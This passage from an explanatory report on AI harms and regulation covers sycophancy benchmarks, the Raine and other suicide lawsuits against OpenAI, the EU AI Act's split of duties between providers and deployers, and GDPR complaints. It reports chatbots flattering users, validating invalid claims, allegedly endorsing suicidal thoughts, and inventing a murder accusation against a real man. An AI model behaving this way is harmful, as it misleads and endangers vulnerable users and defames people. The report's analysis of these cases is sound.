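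Their objections deserve serious consideration. An adult who finds a chatbot's manner comforting is not necessarily being deceived, and OpenAI gave users almost no time to adjust in August. They also had a reasonable case that warmth is different from flattery, since tone made no difference to how people judged their conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A model can kindly tell someone that they owe their sister an apology. However, training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a 2026 Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite.

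### Has sycophancy fallen?

OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke flattery fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. The company ran this test itself, and the result cannot be compared with Cheng and colleagues' figures, which are based on different prompts and a different definition of sycophancy.

The Meta study makes a broader comparison using SycoDrift, a test of 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message contains a claim that the researchers had labelled as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. A grading model rates each reply on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader's ratings matched human judgments on about 92% of 299 examples.

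Across 14 models, all available within about two years of each other, the share of replies flagged for wrongly agreeing with the user ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models were close to zero, so training a model on human feedback does not make frequent flattery inevitable. Models also gave in more to the users who most needed a challenge, averaging 34.2% with those who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% with those who seemed open to it.

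Products that remember their users may make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, wrong agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points. It rose in every model, including by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. In April 2025, OpenAI found that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Deployers can reduce this risk without retraining the model, for example by leaving out the profile when a user asks for criticism or a factual check.

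Sycophancy has therefore fallen in some models, but not throughout the industry. The newest models SycoDrift tested are from the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 generation, so its results do not show whether sycophancy kept falling in the releases of late 2026. Its test messages were also written to provoke agreement, so the rates give little evidence of how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations.

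### Raine v. OpenAI and the later lawsuits

The most serious accusations against ChatGPT concern suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with the chatbot, according to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents his parents. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed, and the case concerns an earlier version of GPT-4o.

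His parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI could block conversations automatically, and did so when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to when users discussed self-harm. They also allege that the company rushed GPT-4o to market despite its safety team's objections, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from an organisation that represents them.

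OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it. This is a substantial defence on causation, but it does not answer the complaint about design, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline repeatedly and still give harmful replies in between. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

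On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that this case and others like it proceed together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that, of eight cases in the plaintiffs' request, five involve a death and only two involve minors, so protections for teenagers would not have covered most of these users.

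In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself. In August the San Francisco court approved the lawyers who will lead the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused a death or whether its design was defective.

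The number of lawsuits is still growing. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private lawsuits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

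In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. This is not evidence that ChatGPT made any of them worse, since a service this large will always have many users in distress, and some may have found help through it. But it means that a small change in how the model responds could affect a very large number of people. In the same report, OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 responded as its experts wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Better training evidently helps, though 9% of the responses were still inadequate.

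### Laws on companion chatbots

Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts bots used only for customer service. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but it can retain information about users between conversations and many of them confide in it, so the law may well apply to it.

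An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also publish and follow a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

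These rules would not have prevented the April update. They regulate what a chatbot discloses and how it responds in a crisis, but not whether its developer rewards agreement in training. Disclosure may also do little against flattery, since the participants who knew their advice came from an AI were influenced just as much. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release, including tests for sycophancy. Such an audit could have caught the update because it would not have depended on whether users liked the answers.

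## The EU AI Act: dividing duties between providers and deployers

The American laws on companion chatbots place duties only on the operator. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and applies in stages, divides responsibility between the providers that make AI available and the deployers that use it in their work. A company that has a system developed by others and puts it on the market under its own name is also a provider, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text.

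The Act's main rules on bias and accuracy do not apply yet. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them, and companies that sell or use hiring software now have until December 2027 to comply.

### Who owes what

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the LLMs behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the European Commission considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Even GPT-3, from 2020, took about three times that many.

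Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, including test results, to give regulators on request, and must give useful information to companies that build products on the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces both requirements. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. EU law lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, so the policy must explain how the provider detects and respects opt-outs. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

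Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit. Under Article 10, the provider must check its data for bias and ensure that they are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) and so that it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state (Article 15).

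Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out. If they control the input data, they must make sure it suits the system's purpose. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. Many deployers wrongly assume that compliance is "the vendor's job", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

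Article 50 adds transparency duties that also apply to ordinary chatbots. Providers must design chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks in generated content. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the example of a shop that would have to put up a notice because its cameras read customers' emotions to choose advertisements. These duties help people recognise AI but do not make its answers more reliable, so a customer who knows that a chatbot is a machine may still act on a wrong answer.

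### A hiring tool built on another company's model

Suppose a Portuguese hotel group buys a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. A Danish software company made the tool by writing a long system prompt for an American developer's LLM. The American developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the Danish company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the hotel group is the deployer. From December 2027 their duties would be as follows:

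| Duty | Who owes it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | American developer | How much detail about sources is enough |
| Representative data and checks for bias | Danish vendor | Whether this covers the LLM's pretraining text |
| Accuracy | Danish vendor | What counts as a correct score for an applicant |
| Human oversight | Vendor designs it, hotel group staffs it | How many rejected applications a person must read |
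| Use according to the instructions | Hotel group | Who is responsible for a cut-off the instructions do not mention |
| Informing applicants | Hotel group | Little, though applicants may not learn how the tool scored them |

According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, Article 25, the Act's rule on supply chains, is based on the principle that accountability follows control. In this example, however, all three companies can affect whom the hotel group interviews.

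Data governance is the hardest duty to assign. Article 10 requires suitable training data for systems developed by training a model. For other systems, the requirement covers only the test data. The Danish company trained nothing, so perhaps it only needs a representative set of test applications. But if the LLM's pretraining text counts as the tool's training data, the company is responsible for trillions of words it has never seen. The American developer does not have this duty, because its model is not a high-risk system. The first reading is more practical, and it would make matched applications like those in correspondence audits the main safeguard against bias.

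If the Danish company trained the LLM further on old hiring decisions, it would have to check those decisions for bias. It would probably not have to publish a summary of them, because companies that adapt a model take on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Danish vendor also depends on the American developer for information. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. The amendment explicitly names AI models, and companies can now be fined for breaking this rule. But a small vendor may have little power to negotiate with a large developer. The agreement should also cover updates. If the developer changes the LLM in March, the vendor's January tests may no longer describe the tool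 it sells, and only the developer may know why the scores changed.

Testing for ethnic bias can require data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law generally restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now lets deployers as well as providers use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary, but it does not oblige deployers to do so. Anyone who uses the data under this rule may not pass them on to others, so the hotel group could not send its applicants' ethnicities to the Danish company for a joint audit. The two could still run tests together on invented applications, and the law requires them to consider synthetic data before using real ethnicity data.

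A different problem arises if the hotel group buys no tool and a manager instead pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, with all a provider's duties. It is debatable whether typing a request is enough to do this. If it is, the chatbot company must help the new provider and hand over documentation, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the terms of use include that restriction, the hotel group could be responsible for a system it cannot inspect.

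The Commission's AI Office would supervise the American model, while national authorities would supervise the Danish vendor and the Portuguese employer. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises both. It also supervises AI built into very large search engines and platforms, which would include Google's AI Overviews and Grok on X.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

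The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most high-risk duties were due to start. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for systems already on the market before August 2026, and a ban on certain sexual-image systems |
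| 2 August 2027 | Training summaries for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in areas such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

The postponement may last much longer than 16 months for some tools. If the Danish company starts selling its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the tool's design. Vendors update LLM products often, so the exemption may not last, but it gives them a reason to put off improvements that would count as a significant change.

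The Omnibus also added the ban on sexual-image systems, which took effect on 2 December. It covers systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as Grok did in early 2026, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make such material.

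This is the Act's clearest division of responsibility, because each party answers for something it controls. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. A provider therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that the fault was in the product rather than the model's weights.

### Enforcement so far

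Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then but now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The Danish vendor could use the last channel if the American developer withheld required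 documentation.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. These questions concern security and loss of control more than biased scores or false answers, so they reveal little about how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules on training data.

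Staffing may limit what the Commission can check. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). 高 notes that many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for telling the Commission which authority would act as the contact point for supervising AI systems, and that only eight had done so by March 2026.

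### Are the training-data summaries useful?

The public summary is meant to help people such as authors and website owners exercise their rights. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although several of these companies had released new models since the duty to publish summaries began. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

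The researchers found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They scored each on up to 242 points, such as whether it named a contact and described its data sources clearly. The Swiss Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Nothing in the document identified it as a summary under the Act, so Microsoft may not have intended it as one.

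High scores show that a developer can complete the Commission's six-page form properly, but the researchers could not verify the answers because they could not inspect the training data. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result, which is less independent than two separate assessments. The search took place before enforcement began, and larger companies may have published summaries since.

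Even a well-completed summary would be of limited use to an author like Andrea Bartz. The Act calls for an overview that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so the summary does not have to list individual books. It could show that a developer had used a large collection of books, which might give authors a reason to investigate, but Bartz would probably still have to go to court to find out whether her own novels were in it.

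### False statements and the GDPR

The Act has no general requirement that a chatbot's output be true. Article 15 requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, and most uses of a general chatbot are not high-risk. A lawyer who gets an invented citation from ChatGPT therefore cannot claim a breach of Article 15. The Munich publishers won under general German law on damage to reputation.

Lawmakers could have required providers, for example, to publish error rates or to correct a false statement once someone has reported it. Such requirements would be milder than a general duty of truth, which would be impossible to meet and would leave regulators to settle disputes about history or politics.

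An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers part of this gap for statements about people. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. The GDPR protects individuals, so it could help the doctor in Aachen but not a publishing company.

The Austrian privacy group noyb tested this principle in April 2024 with a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong instead of replying that it did not know. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports noyb's claim that OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because this was not possible.

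In March 2025 the group filed a more serious complaint in Norway. A man had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb (2025) argued that OpenAI, by warning that outputs may be inaccurate, effectively admits it cannot comply with the accuracy principle. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false statement and adjust its model. It also wants a fine, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

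The argument about the warning probably goes too far. The GDPR requires reasonable steps, and a company can admit that its product makes mistakes and still correct them promptly. It is harder to say what a correction would involve, because an LLM has no entry for each person that someone could edit, like the birthday field in a customer database. OpenAI could block answers about the man, which would protect him from the accusation but would also suppress true statements and leave the weights unchanged. noyb acknowledged that a newer version of ChatGPT, which searches the web, might be less likely to repeat the claim.

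Neither complaint appears to have produced a fine. The Irish data protection authority had taken over the Norwegian case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending about 20 months after filing. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* counts only one GDPR fine for generative AI, the €15 million that Italy's regulator imposed on OpenAI in 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. So far, the German injunctions against Google have brought quicker results than these complaints for people and businesses wronged by false AI statements.

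### California and Colorado

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act and leaves many of these questions to lawsuits such as the one against Workday, but some states have passed narrower laws. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must say, for example, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Like the EU's summary, it describes collections of data and need not list every work. xAI sued to overturn the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

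Colorado came closest to the EU's approach. Its 2024 AI law required both developers and deployers of systems used for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027, so the original duty never applied. The new law relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and giving people a chance to have a human review them. This may help a rejected applicant challenge a mistake, but the old duty was better suited to finding a vendor's one-point bias against a group, which would be hard to see from any single explanation.

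### Too costly or too weak?

Industry's main objection is cost, and EU lawmakers partly accepted it. The preamble to the Omnibus calls the compliance burden "heavier than expected", mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. A vendor that designed its tests before the standards existed might have to repeat them. Such costs are hardest on small companies. If testing and paperwork cost €100,000, a vendor with ten customers has to recover €10,000 from each, while one with 1,000 customers needs only €100 from each.

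The delay is easier to justify for paperwork than for bias checks. A vendor doesn't need a European standard to test its own tool with matched applications. The Act will impose no duty to check for bias until at least December 2027, although ordinary discrimination law still protects applicants. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it.

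Civil society groups object that the Act relies too much on what companies report about themselves. In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter with researchers and two members of the European Parliament. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

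The letter is about the most advanced models, but the objection also applies to hiring tools. Outside bodies must assess some biometric systems, while the provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance. The Danish vendor would choose its own test applications, judge the results and declare that the tool meets the Act's requirements. A regulator could later ask for the evidence, but it would need a reason to look at the tool, and rejected applicants rarely see enough to give the regulator that reason.
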